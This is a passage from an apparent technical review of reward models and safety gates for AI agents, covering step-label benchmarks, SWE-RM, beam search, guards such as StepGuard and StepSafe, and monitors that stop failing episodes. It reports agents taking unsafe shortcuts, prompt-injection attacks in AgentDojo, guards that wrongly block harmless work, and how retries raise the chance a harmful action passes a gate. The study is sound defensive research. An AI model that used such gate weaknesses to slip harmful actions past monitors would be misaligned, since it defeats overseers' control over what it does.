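Fan and colleagues then prompted 20 language models to label the same steps. The best, a version of Gemini 3 Flash that reasons before answering, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly, which is close to the agreement between the two groups of people. The best open model, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, got 68.5%, and most of the smaller ones got between 52% and 63%. According to the benchmark's statistics, roughly 63% of the steps are correct, so a program that labelled every step +1 would beat most of the open models.

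Finding the first error in an episode is harder. Gemini found it in 65.8% of episodes and the best open model in 52.0%. Performance also fell on the longest quarter of episodes, by 4 to 13 points for judging single steps and 11 to 22 points for finding the first error. This is a serious weakness because developers would most like to use step scores on long episodes.

Both the best closed model and the best open one gave too many steps a +1. They misjudged neutral steps most often, perhaps because the value of a search or a file listing often becomes clear only later. A gate built on such a model would let many bad steps through. The size of the bias depends heavily on the prompt. In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B two standard prompts for judging key actions by agents that operate desktop software. With one prompt, it accepted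 95.1% of the good actions and rejected only 36.6% of the bad ones. With the other, it accepted 69.8% and rejected 72.0%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 67.3% and 70.8%, so the prompt mostly changed how readily the model accepted actions.

Shang and colleagues raised accuracy to 81.3% with the same language model by dividing each episode into subgoals and judging actions within them. Their method also looks at later actions, so it can assign credit after an episode but can't block an action before it happens. Even with that extra information, it caught just 57.2% of the errors on a benchmark with a label for every step, and only 30.6% of the steps it flagged were actually wrong.

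In *ToolPRMBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) directly test whether a model ranks actions in the right order. Each of the 984 cases contains the history of an episode, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one, and the model has to choose between the two actions, so guessing gets 50%. They made the cases in two ways. For some, they followed a known correct solution, asked an agent for its own next action at one step, and used that as the wrong action if it differed from the solution. For others, they let an agent run freely, kept the failed episodes, and had a language model find the first error and write a correction. Three language models then checked each pair, and people reviewed some of the disputed ones. In a sample of 100 checked cases, the models' verdicts agreed with human judgment on 96.

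General-purpose models available through an API, all from 2025, averaged between 73% and 75%. Four reward models trained for mathematics or web browsing averaged between 49% and 53%, no better than guessing. The best average, 78.6%, came from a small model that Li and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, partly on cases from two of the benchmark's four sources.

The small model's lead depends on one source, a set of function-calling tasks called BFCL. It scored 86.4% there, while GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 41% and 46%, which is worse than guessing. On the other three sources, GPT-5 and Claude average about 85% and the small model 76%. GPT-5's low score on BFCL is odd because it was one of the three models that had checked the labels. The BFCL labels may follow conventions that a model can learn from examples but not from the history alone.

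Accuracy on these pairs seems to matter in practice. When Li and colleagues used the models for best-of-8 selection, those with higher benchmark accuracy produced larger gains. Models with accuracy below 50% often made the agent perform worse than it did without selection.

Neither benchmark shows how well a score predicts success. Fan and colleagues found that even in failed BFCL episodes, 64% of the steps were correct. Their scheme would probably give a 0 or −1 to the trial edit at step 14 of the repair, even though that edit revealed where the fault was. Step labels can still help judge a whole episode. In a best-of-8 test on web research, one DeepSeek model selected a correct answer 56.6% of the time using its outcome judgments alone and 64.2% when it also used its step labels. All the percentages in this test are multiples of 1/53, which suggests that there were only 53 tasks and that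 the step labels improved the result by four tasks.

### SWE-RM, a score for finished episodes

The most detailed study of accuracy for coding agents is of SWE-RM, the outcome reward model from Shum and colleagues. SWE-RM scores complete episodes, including the final patch, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate a forecast would be at step 14 of a 40-step episode, before the remaining steps and the patch exist.

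Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 episodes from three language models and kept about 100,000 usable ones. They labelled each by running the tests that came with the task, and dropped tasks that no attempt had solved because their tests were often unfair. SWE-RM has 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active at a time. Training took about 20 hours on four machines with H100 processors. To test SWE-RM and its variants, they ran agents 32 times on each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and computed AUC and ECE over all 16,000 episodes together.

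More training data improved both patch selection and how well the scores separated successes from failures. Models trained on fewer than 5,000 episodes sometimes selected worse patches as the number of candidates rose, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad patch with an undeservedly high score. Above 25,000 episodes, selection improved only slightly, but the scores kept getting better at separating successes from failures. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.481 with 500 training episodes to about a seventh of that with 100,000.

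The mix of successes and failures in the training data had a large effect on calibration and little effect on selection. These are the results for episodes by Qwen3-Coder-Max, the stronger of the two Qwen agents:

| Successes to failures in training | AUC | ECE | Success rate, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
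| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

A likely reason is that a reward model learns how common success is in its training data. At 1:8, only 11% of the training episodes were successes, while the agent succeeded 67% of the time. The difference is 0.56, close to the measured ECE of 0.541. This explanation is incomplete, because it predicts a larger error at 1:4 than at 1:2. But the table shows that a badly calibrated model can pick patches as well as a much better calibrated one.

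Shum and colleagues also varied the source of the episodes. Mixing the evaluated agent's own episodes with those of Claude Sonnet 4 gave the highest AUC for both Qwen agents. For Qwen3-Coder-Max, this mix also gave the lowest success rate in selection, although the success rates ranged only from 70.2% to 71.0%. Among task collections used alone, SWE-rebench gave the best ranking and SWE-smith gave the lowest ECE.

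The reward model's context length made a clearer difference. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the model could score only 12.5% of the episodes, and best-of-32 selection succeeded on 67.4% of issues, barely above the agent's 67.0% without selection. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, it could score every episode, and selection succeeded on 74.4% of issues.

The final SWE-RM raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6% and of the smaller Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0%, again with 32 attempts per issue. Selecting patches by running automatically generated tests reached at most 67.6% for Max and 54.6% for Flash. An older reward model, trained on a dataset called SWE-Gym, had almost the same AUC as SWE-RM on the Flash episodes (0.776 versus 0.783), but it selected successful patches for just 51.2% of issues, slightly worse than picking at random. Its 32,000-token limit may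 partly explain this, but the comparison also shows that an AUC pooled over all tasks can be a poor guide to how well a model selects among attempts at a single task.

SWE-RM did less well in an outside test, in which Yao and colleagues used it to choose among eight attempts by newer agents. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, it raised the success rate from 58.6% with random choice to 61.6%, while a perfect selector would have reached 76.2%. For Qwen 3.6 27B, it raised the rate from 64.5% to 67.6%, out of a possible 78.6%. In each case, it achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement. It did slightly better with four Nemotron attempts to choose from (62.2%) than with eight. Yao and colleagues suspect that SWE-RM transfers poorly to agents and tools unlike those in its training data. They were using it as a baseline for their own method, but one would expect this kind of decline from a model trained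 on other agents' episodes.

### Equal selection, unequal training

Shum and colleagues began to measure AUC and calibration after two early reward models performed about equally well at selection but very differently as rewards in reinforcement learning. Selection with model A raised an agent's success rate by 4.7 points, and selection with model B raised it by 4.5. The agent trained with model A improved steadily, while training with model B became unstable and eventually collapsed. Model A's AUC was 0.095 higher, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was about a third of model B's. Shum and colleagues conclude that a reward model for training needs a high AUC and good calibration as well as good selection.

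The comparison supports the advice not to choose a model for training based on selection results alone. It doesn't show that calibration caused the collapse. AUC and calibration changed together, so either could have caused it, as could something else. Both models had 20,000 training episodes, but model A's came from several agents and several collections of tasks, with two successes for every failure. Model B's came from a single collection and from a different agent than the one it was scoring, with four failures for every success.

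Using a calibrated score as the reward doesn't necessarily give the same average update as using the true outcome, contrary to what Shum and colleagues argue. A model that gives every attempt at a task the same score, equal to the agent's success rate on that task, is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which attempts the agent should repeat. Miscalibration can also make updates less noisy, although they claim it always makes them noisier. If every score is exactly half the true probability, every update is half as large and its variance falls to a quarter.

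Calibration is not necessary either. The training method in these experiments subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction cancels any constant error, and the division cancels any constant stretching or squeezing. The squeezed scores from earlier, with 0.54 in place of 0.9 and 0.46 in place of 0.1, are badly calibrated but would train the agent exactly as the original scores do.

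This normalisation does not remove errors that differ between attempts at the same task, and model B seems to have made many of them. Shum and colleagues plotted the scores of 32 attempts at each of eight randomly chosen issues. Model A mostly gave high scores to successes and low scores to failures, while model B often gave low scores to successes and inflated scores to failures. Such mistakes do not affect best-of-32 selection as long as the top-scored patch is good, but training uses the score of every attempt. The collapse may well have happened because model B misranked attempts below the top-scored one, which a pooled AUC captures only in part. One could test this by correcting model B's calibration with a fixed increasing function, which leaves its ranking unchanged, and then repeating the training.

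In their main training experiment, Shum and colleagues combined the score with the test results. A patch that passed the tests earned 1 plus its score, a patch that failed earned only its score, and an unfinished attempt earned its score minus 0.5. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a passing patch never earned less than a failing one, and the score only ranked attempts with the same test result.

The agent trained with the combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared to 51.8% for the agent trained with tests alone. The difference is 15 issues out of 500. With one attempt per issue, each percentage has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so this result alone is weak evidence. The combined reward also scored highest on four other coding benchmarks, about 1.5 to 2.5 points above tests alone, which makes a real benefit more likely.

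Training with SWE-RM's score alone led to faster early progress than the combined reward but a worse final result on SWE-bench Verified. On the other four benchmarks, it worked about as well as training with the tests alone. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, for example, the agent solved 31.3% after training with the score and 30.0% after training with the tests. It solved only 15.0% after training with another reward model, which Shum and colleagues describe as poorly calibrated. Calibration wasn't the only difference, since that model had learned from just 5,000 episodes, all from one collection of tasks.

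The combined reward probably helps most when all 16 attempts in a group fail, because their scores can still differ when their test results are the same. But dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences. If half the failed attempts score 0.02 and the other half 0.04, the update is as strong as if half of them had passed the tests. The benefit therefore depends on whether a difference of 0.02 between two failed patches reflects a real difference in quality, which neither pooled AUC nor ECE measures.

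## How does the score choose or block an agent's next action?

A reward model can score an agent's next action before the action runs. The developer can use the scores to choose among several proposed actions, or to decide whether to run the action when the agent proposes only one.

### Choosing among sampled actions

The simplest method is re-ranking, the step-by-step selection that Choudhury uses, in which only the highest-scoring of several candidate actions runs.

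Zhai and colleagues tested re-ranking with five candidate actions per step on 100 WebShop tasks and 100 HotPotQA questions. Their reward model learned from labels taken from the search trees of an agent, Phi-3-mini, and has 1.3 billion parameters, about a third as many as that agent. They then used the reward model, without further training, to guide three other agents. The table gives average final rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. WebShop also awards partial credit.

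| Agent | WebShop, alone | WebShop, re-ranked | HotPotQA, alone | HotPotQA, re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

GPT-4-turbo's gains were small for a test of 100 tasks, but re-ranking did better in all eight comparisons. Most of the benefit came from the first few candidates. Phi-3-mini's reward on WebShop was 0.30 with one candidate per step, 0.50 with three, 0.61 with five and 0.63 with seven.

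Selecting among candidate actions at every step can work much better than selecting among finished attempts, because one bad step can ruin an attempt. If a task takes ten steps, each sampled action is right with probability 0.6, and a single wrong action means failure, then an attempt succeeds with probability 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 3%. If the agent instead samples five candidates at each step, and a perfect scorer picks a right one whenever there is one, each step goes right with probability 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 0.99, and the attempt succeeds 90% of the time. Both methods sample 50 actions. Scoring errors also compound, so if the scorer picks a right action only 90% of the time at each step, the attempt succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

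Zhai and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. They let Phi-3-mini make five complete attempts at each task and kept the one with the highest real reward. This scored 0.50 on WebShop and 0.34 on HotPotQA. Re-ranking scored 0.61 and 0.35 without seeing a real reward during the task. When they trained Phi-3-mini on data from the same kind of search, the best of three training methods scored 0.53 and 0.27. Re-ranking also works with commercial models whose weights the developer can't change.

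### Keeping several attempts going

Re-ranking commits the agent to one action at a time. Step-level beam search instead keeps N unfinished episodes going side by side and samples M candidate actions for each:

1. Put the task description on the list as the first prefix.
2. For every unfinished prefix on the list, sample M candidate actions from the agent.
3. Score each candidate together with its prefix.
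4. Keep the N highest-scoring combinations and discard the rest.
5. Run each remaining action in its own copy of the environment, and add the output to its prefix.
6. Go back to step 2 until every episode on the list has ended or hit the step limit. Return the one with the highest score.

Beam search with N = 1 is the same as re-ranking. A larger N helps when the top scores are close. Suppose that at step 10 of the repair, opening the date-formatting file scores 0.25 and printing the empty date field scores 0.22. Re-ranking would only open the file. Beam search with N = 2 does both, in separate copies of the sandbox. If the file turns out to be irrelevant and the printed field shows what goes wrong, the prefix that printed the field will score higher in the next round.

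Xi and colleagues tested beam search with their AgentPRM in WebShop, BabyAI and TextCraft, a text game in which the agent crafts Minecraft items from ingredients. Each test set had 90 to 100 tasks. These results for an agent with 3 billion parameters are success rates in percent, except in BabyAI, where they are average rewards on the same scale. 4×4 means N = 4 and M = 4.

| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
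|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| AgentPRM, 2×2 | 61.0 | 84.4 | 47.4 |
| AgentPRM, 4×4 | 72.5 | 89.6 | 51.5 |
| AgentPRM, 8×8 | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |
| Each step labelled with the final reward, 8×8 | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Outcome reward model, 8×8 | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |

Wider search helps only if the scores are good enough. A smaller agent, with 0.5 billion parameters, solved 30.5% of WebShop tasks without search. With beam search guided by an outcome reward model, it solved 19.5% at 2×2 and 8.0% at 8×8. An outcome reward model learns from finished episodes, so its scores for unfinished ones are unreliable, and a wider search creates more chances for a bad prefix to score highest.

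The search can also only choose a good action if the agent proposes it. In TextCraft, the smaller agent improved only from 27.8% to 32.9% with AgentPRM at 8×8. Training the agent on its own successful episodes reached the same 32.9% without search.

An 8×8 beam search samples and scores 64 actions per step. In WebShop, where Xi and colleagues allow six steps, that is up to 384 actions, compared to six for a single attempt. Best-of-64 selection is a fairer comparison because it samples about as many actions. For the 3-billion-parameter agent in WebShop, beam search scored slightly higher than best-of-64, at 76.0% to 74.0%. In BabyAI, beam search scored 89.8, below both best-of-64 at 94.4 and best-of-8 at 91.4. Perhaps the scores there are more reliable for finished episodes than for unfinished ones. Xi and colleagues describe their model as more than eight times as compute-efficient as the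 alternatives, but this refers to how many complete attempts different reward models need in best-of-n selection, so it doesn't show that beam search uses less compute than other ways of using the score.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Like tree search, beam search needs an environment whose earlier states can be copied or restored. A coding sandbox allows this if the developer saves its state after each step or replays the earlier commands. In a real shop, eight prefixes could lead to eight orders, and discarding seven of the episodes would not cancel their orders. Payments and changes to a live database raise the same problem. Copied sandboxes can also affect each other if their commands reach the same outside server.

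Zhai and colleagues use tree search only to collect training labels, not when the agent is at work, both for this reason and because of the number of tokens it uses. Re-ranking runs only one action per step, so the agent can choose without undoing anything. Unlike beam search, though, it can't drop a prefix after a bad output. A developer could search freely among actions that only read information and re-rank those that change something.

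But re-ranking always runs one of the candidates, even if all of them are harmful. Preventing this requires a gate, which can refuse an action even when there is no better alternative.

### Success and safety need different scores

A score for task success is a poor safety gate because a harmful action can still complete the task. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear YouTube from the browser history. Deleting the whole history does this, so a model that predicts success on the stated request would correctly give it a high score, even though it also deletes entries the user never asked to delete.

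*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) contains 45 desktop tasks of this kind, including the YouTube one. Each keeps the user's original instruction but changes files or settings so that a convenient shortcut would do damage, while a safe way to finish remains. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the stated goal in all 45 tasks but violated a safety condition in 17. A score that perfectly predicted whether the agent would achieve the stated goal would have been 1 for all 45 episodes.

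An action can be safe but useless, so Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan use three labels. An action is "allowed" if it is an appropriate next step, "unrelated" if it is harmless but doesn't advance the task, and "unsafe" if it could do damage beyond what the task requires.

A developer who wants both success and safety can discard every candidate action whose probability of harm is above a threshold, then re-rank the rest by their chance of success. Adding the two scores is riskier, because a large enough gain in expected success could outweigh a serious danger.

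### How StepGuard judges an action

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to check an agent's tool calls before they run. Its input is the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, all earlier actions and outputs, and the proposed action. The model writes a short analysis, a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", and the type of risk, if any. The verdict is a label rather than a number, so training fixes the threshold. To adjust it later, a developer would have to use the probability the model assigns to the word "unsafe".

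Harmful actions are too rare in real records to provide enough training examples, so Zheng and colleagues generated examples with a language model. The language model plans a task in which a particular step is the first unsafe one, then plays through the plan with simulated tool outputs. It then returns to the point just before the unsafe step and writes two other continuations, one in which the agent declines the risky action and one in which it recognises the risk and continues safely. A fourth episode uses the same tools for a harmless task.

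This design keeps a model from distinguishing safe and unsafe continuations by their context, because they share a prefix, and from treating a tool's name as proof of danger, because the harmless episode uses the same tools. But language models also wrote the labels and did most of the quality control. In the one batch with published figures, 31% of the generated groups passed the checks.

The model first learned to imitate 3,000 worked examples. Zheng and colleagues then used group-relative training on 4,000 more, with eight sampled answers per example. An answer earned 0.5 for the right verdict and another 0.5 if it also named the right type of risk. After the first stage, the model was much better at recognising unsafe cases than safe ones, so they changed the size of the updates in the second:

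A′ = c × w × A

A is the usual group-relative advantage of an answer. The factor c corrects for unequal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, and w gives more weight to whichever class the model is currently less accurate on. For example, if the goal is equal accuracy and the model is 20 points less accurate on safe cases, w is 1.4 for safe cases and 1 for unsafe ones.

After the imitation stage, the model correctly classified 91.1% of unsafe cases and 69.3% of safe ones. After the second stage, it correctly classified 86.4% and 78.4%, respectively. Overall accuracy rose only from 79.7% to 82.2%, so much of the change was a trade of fewer false alarms for more missed unsafe cases, similar to the effect of raising the threshold for flagging a case. Of the 307 false alarms that remained across the test benchmarks, 44% were harmless uses of sensitive tools, 26% involved suspicious material that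 the agent had handled safely, and 21% were inefficient or irrelevant work that the model mistook for a danger.

Zheng and colleagues also used StepGuard as a gate on a working agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks, some of the data contain instructions planted by an outsider. With the gate, the share of these attacks that succeeded fell from 25.1% to 1.2%, while the agent's success rate on its assigned tasks stayed about the same (89.7% without the gate, 90.7% with it). In AgentDyn, which has longer and more open-ended tasks, the attack success rate fell from 21.2% to 9.3%, but the task success rate also fell, from 73.3% to 66.7%.

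The paper's main claim is that the gate reduced successful attacks by 77% while task success fell by 2.8 points. These figures are averages over AgentDojo and AgentDyn and leave out AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests with a separate measure for harmless ones. On AgentHarm, the score for harmful behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%. The gate can therefore reduce task success much more in one setting than in another. Each check took about 0.6 seconds, and all checks together accounted for 7% of the time per task in AgentDojo.

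### What happens after a block

A gate that blocks an action can end the episode, ask a person, or have the agent revise its proposal. In StepGuard's experiments, the agent was told to reconsider but was not shown the guard's analysis. The gate in Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's experiments gave the agent a brief reason for the block and allowed two more proposals. If the gate rejected both, the episode ended as a failure.

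Revision helped little in the 45 altered desktop tasks. The best gate, a prompted Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had correctly classified 79.9% of 324 human-labelled actions, but the agent finished 28 of the 45 tasks safely both with and without it. Unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15. The gate turned one unsafe run into a safe success and ended another, but it also ended a run that had succeeded without it.

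One likely reason is that most of the 324 actions came from easier situations. On the 58 taken from the altered tasks, the same gate was right only half the time. The gate also receives only the instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, whereas StepGuard receives all the earlier steps as well.

Revision also gives a harmful plan more than one chance to pass the gate. Suppose a gate detects 95% of harmful actions, the agent makes three harmful proposals in a row, and the gate's errors are independent. The probability that at least one proposal passes is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, compared with 5% for a single proposal. Limiting retries therefore makes the gate safer, as well as preventing endless revision.

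Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, trained a guard that chooses between continuing, asking for clarification and stopping. For each harmful episode, they had a language model mark the first step at which the danger is visible, the step that breaks a rule, and the last step at which an intervention can still prevent the harm. The guard's training reward depends on where the proposed action falls:

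| Point in the episode | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any visible danger | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Danger visible, no rule broken yet | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Action breaks a rule, but harm comes later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Rule already broken, harm still to come | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last chance to prevent the harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Asking for clarification is the best response as long as it might still resolve the problem. At the last chance, only stopping earns a positive reward. Harmless episodes always count as "before any visible danger", so the guard loses a point for every unnecessary question.

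Penalties alone don't show the guard why a suspicious-looking action was fine, so Gu and colleagues also have it write rules about its recurring false alarms. They keep a rule only if it would allow the flagged action in at least half of a small sample of those false alarms and in none of a set of similar real violations. The rules they keep guide further training. The guard left 77.1% of harmless episodes uninterrupted with feedback on violations alone, and 80.0% with the rules added.

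On 4,033 recorded episodes from five benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter version of the finished guard failed to intervene in time in 27.6% of harmful episodes and left 80.0% of harmless ones alone. The 8-billion-parameter version missed 21.7% of harmful episodes and left 74.8% of harmless ones alone. In the same test, StepGuard missed 32.7% and left 78.5% alone. Claude Sonnet 5, given only a prompt, missed 22.2% and left 88.5% alone, so a specialised guard is not necessarily more accurate than a strong general model. A low miss rate means little by itself, since the ShieldAgent guard missed only 4.7% of harmful episodes but interrupted about two thirds of the harmless ones.

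The miss rates may also look better than they should, because any intervention before the harm counts as a success. A guard that raises a false alarm at step 3 gets credit for preventing harm that would have come at step 9. In a subset of 1,260 harmful episodes, the larger StepSafe model first intervened at the last chance to prevent the harm in 29.3% of cases and missed 10.9%. It intervened earlier in the remaining 60%, and some of those interventions were probably false alarms that happened to come before the harm.

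Gu and colleagues tested the guard on recorded runs, treating each run as over once the guard asked a question or stopped the agent. Because no one answered the questions, the results show how well the guard times its interventions, but not how many tasks an agent could finish if the guard asked a question instead of stopping it.

### Where to put the threshold

The right threshold depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, given everything the gate can see. Let C_pass be the cost of letting a harmful action through and C_block the cost of blocking a harmless one. Running the action has an expected cost of p × C_pass, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block. Blocking is cheaper if

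p × C_pass > (1 − p) × C_block

or, solving for p,

p > C_block / (C_block + C_pass)

If a wrong block costs $1 of someone's time and a wrong pass costs $99, the gate should block any action with more than a 1% chance of harm. If a wrong pass costs $9,999, the threshold drops to 0.01%. The threshold should therefore vary by action, since wrongly deleting customer records costs far more than wrongly listing files. These thresholds are correct only if the score is a calibrated probability of harm.

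A wrong block may delay the agent by a few seconds if the agent can quickly revise its action, but it can waste the whole attempt if it ends a 40-step repair. A gate that lets the agent revise can therefore use a lower threshold for blocking than one that ends the episode.

Suppose the gate can also ask a person, who always answers correctly, and each question costs C_ask. Asking is cheaper than running the action if p is above C_ask / C_pass, and cheaper than blocking it if p is below 1 − C_ask / C_block. With costs of $1 for a question, $10 for a wrong block and $90 for a wrong pass, the gate should ask when p is between about 0.01 and 0.90. Without the option to ask, it would block everything above 0.10. In practice the range for asking is narrower because people make mistakes, especially if most of the questions they get are pointless.

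Pointless interventions are hard to avoid when harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a gate detects 95% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful and 99,900 are harmless. The gate blocks 95 of the harmful ones and 999 of the harmless ones, so the share of its blocks that are right is

95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

This gate may still be worth having, even though it makes about 10.5 wrong blocks for every harm it prevents. It does more good than harm if a wrong pass is more than 10.5 times as bad as a wrong block. For half of its blocks to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%.

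The same arithmetic affects how a developer should read a guard's score. StepGuard's training set was half safe and half unsafe. Suppose a guard trained on such a set gives an action a 0.95 probability of harm, or odds of 19 to 1, and is well calibrated on its training data. If one in 1,000 actions is harmful in actual use and nothing else differs, the odds fall to 19/999, a probability of about 2%. The gate should still block the action if its threshold is 1%, but not if it is 10%.

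False alarms also accumulate over an episode. If each harmless step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 40 steps is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

so the gate interrupts a third of all harmless episodes. For a 200-step episode, the figure is 87%. To interrupt only 5% of 40-step episodes, the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.13% per step. The StepSafe version that leaves 80% of harmless episodes alone would leave only 0.8⁴, or 41%, alone if they were four times as long and the errors were independent.

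Real errors are unlikely to be independent. For example, a guard that wrongly scores a payment tool as risky may flag every payment in one task and nothing in the next. With an average false-alarm rate of 1% per step, the share of 40-step episodes interrupted could be as low as 1%, if the guard flags every step in those episodes, or as high as 40%, if no episode gets more than one false alarm. Clustered errors interrupt fewer tasks, but revising the action is less likely to help because the guard will probably reject the next attempt too.

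StepGuard's false-alarm rate depends heavily on the cases it judges. It misjudged 21.6% of the safe cases in Zheng and colleagues' comparison of training methods, and at that rate almost every 40-step episode would have at least one false alarm. On a benchmark of single actions derived from AgentDojo, the rate was at most about 6%, because StepGuard misjudged only 4.3% of all cases and at least 71.1% of the cases were safe. (Another guard recognised none of the unsafe actions there and still got 71.1% of cases right.) With about four checks per task, a 6% rate would interrupt about a fifth of harmless tasks. The agent's success in AgentDojo didn't fall, so either false alarms were rarer than that or the agent usually recovered from them.

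Checking fewer actions reduces both problems. Suppose only five of the 40 steps can change anything outside the sandbox, and all harmful actions are among those five. A gate that checks only these steps, again with 95% detection and 1% false alarms, interrupts about 5% of harmless episodes instead of 33%. One in 125 checked actions is now harmful, so 43% of the gate's blocks are correct instead of 9%. Limiting checks this way is easiest when an agent has separate tools for reading and writing. On a command line, almost any command could do either, so the developer would first need a reliable way to tell which commands to check.

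## Can the score replace the rest of an episode?

A gate can stop a single action or a whole episode, and stopping the episode saves all the remaining steps. When an agent is doing real work, stopping an episode that would have succeeded loses a finished patch. In training, the developer needs only the episode's reward, so a predicted reward could replace the real one.

### Stopping an agent at work

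In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models as monitors to stop coding agents that are likely to fail. The monitor scores an episode from the step number and the last three actions with their outputs, first at step 5 and then after every third step. A single score above the threshold ends the episode. Liang and colleagues therefore used the highest score from each successful calibration episode to set a threshold that would stop at most 5% of those episodes.

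They judge the monitor by the cost per solved task. Let g be the share of the agent's running cost that stopping avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and r the share of successful episodes that the monitor stops by mistake. Then

new cost per solved task / old cost per solved task = (1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

and stopping pays only if g > m + r. Skipping tasks at random would give g = r on average with no monitoring cost, so a monitor that meets this condition does better than leaving some tasks out.

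With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent on SWE-bench Verified, the monitor reduced the cost per solved task by 4.5% and kept 99.0% of the successes, but it caught only six of 119 failures. On SWE-bench Pro, where successful repairs take longer, the monitor used the same threshold and stopped 40 of the 144 successful episodes (27.8%), even though its AUC was almost the same (0.614, compared with 0.622). This may be partly because longer episodes go through more checks. The cost per solved task still fell by 24.2%, but a developer who needs those 40 repairs has to pay for them again.

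A better monitor can also cost more than it saves. On Verified episodes by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 5 had an AUC of 0.747 as a prompted monitor, compared with 0.561 for the small monitor. It avoided 16.0% of the running cost, but its checks added 44.9%, so the cost per solved task rose by 34.7%.

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, predict failure from the agent's internal activations, which requires access to the model's weights. They check each of the first six rounds and set the six thresholds together so that a chosen share of successful episodes survives all the checks. With a target of 90%, this saved between 25% and 60% of generated tokens in TextCraft and WebShop, depending on the agent. They also calculate that if n successful test episodes all survive, a developer can be 95% confident that the true survival rate is at least 0.05^(1/n), so guaranteeing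 a 99% survival rate takes at least 299 successful episodes. The guarantee holds only for tasks and agents like those in the test.

An agent can also predict its own failure. In *BAGEN* (2026), stopping an episode whenever the model predicted that it could not finish within its budget saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed episodes but lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

### Precog-RM compares an attempt with earlier ones

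Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, built a reward model called Precog-RM that predicts an episode's outcome from labelled attempts at the same task. A fixed text encoder turns every action and every output into a list of 3,072 numbers. A small trained network then combines these into a single point for the whole episode. The average point of the labelled successes serves as one reference, and the average point of the labelled failures as the other. If d_success and d_fail are a new attempt's distances to the two references, its score is

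p = 1 / (1 + e^(d_success − d_fail))

An attempt at distance 1.0 from the successes and 2.4 from the failures scores 0.80. A new task requires new reference points but no further training. To train the network, Gill and colleagues repeatedly pick a task, form reference points from four successes and four failures, and adjust the network so that it correctly classifies other attempts at that task.

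They tested it with three agents on τ²-Bench (simulated customer service), BFCLv3 (function calls) and AgentClinic (medical interviews that end in a diagnosis). They computed AUC separately for each task, which is the comparison that selection and group-relative training depend on. These are the results for finished episodes of held-out tasks, with four labelled successes and four labelled failures per task:

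| Benchmark | Trained on this benchmark | Trained on the other two | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 0.923 | 0.816 | 0.829 |
| BFCLv3 | 0.879 | 0.763 | 0.807 |
| AgentClinic | 0.793 | 0.623 | 0.678 |

With about 33 labelled attempts per task, the AUC for individual agents ranged from 0.925 to 0.950 on τ²-Bench, 0.873 to 0.923 on BFCLv3, and 0.777 to 0.865 on AgentClinic. All of these tasks had both successes and failures, because the method needs both to form its reference points.

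The model transfers well to new agents but not to new kinds of task. When trained on one agent's episodes, it had an average AUC of 0.795 on the other agents. Training on two agents raised the AUC on the third to 0.835, close to the 0.86 it reached on agents from its training data. But on an unfamiliar benchmark, it did worse than a network with random weights.

AgentClinic is difficult partly because the interview doesn't fully determine the diagnosis. When Gill and colleagues had the agents redo only the final diagnosis ten times for each interview, between 17% and 34% of the interviews produced a real mixture of right and wrong answers. They estimate that this limits even a perfect model to an AUC of 0.89 to 0.95, depending on the agent.

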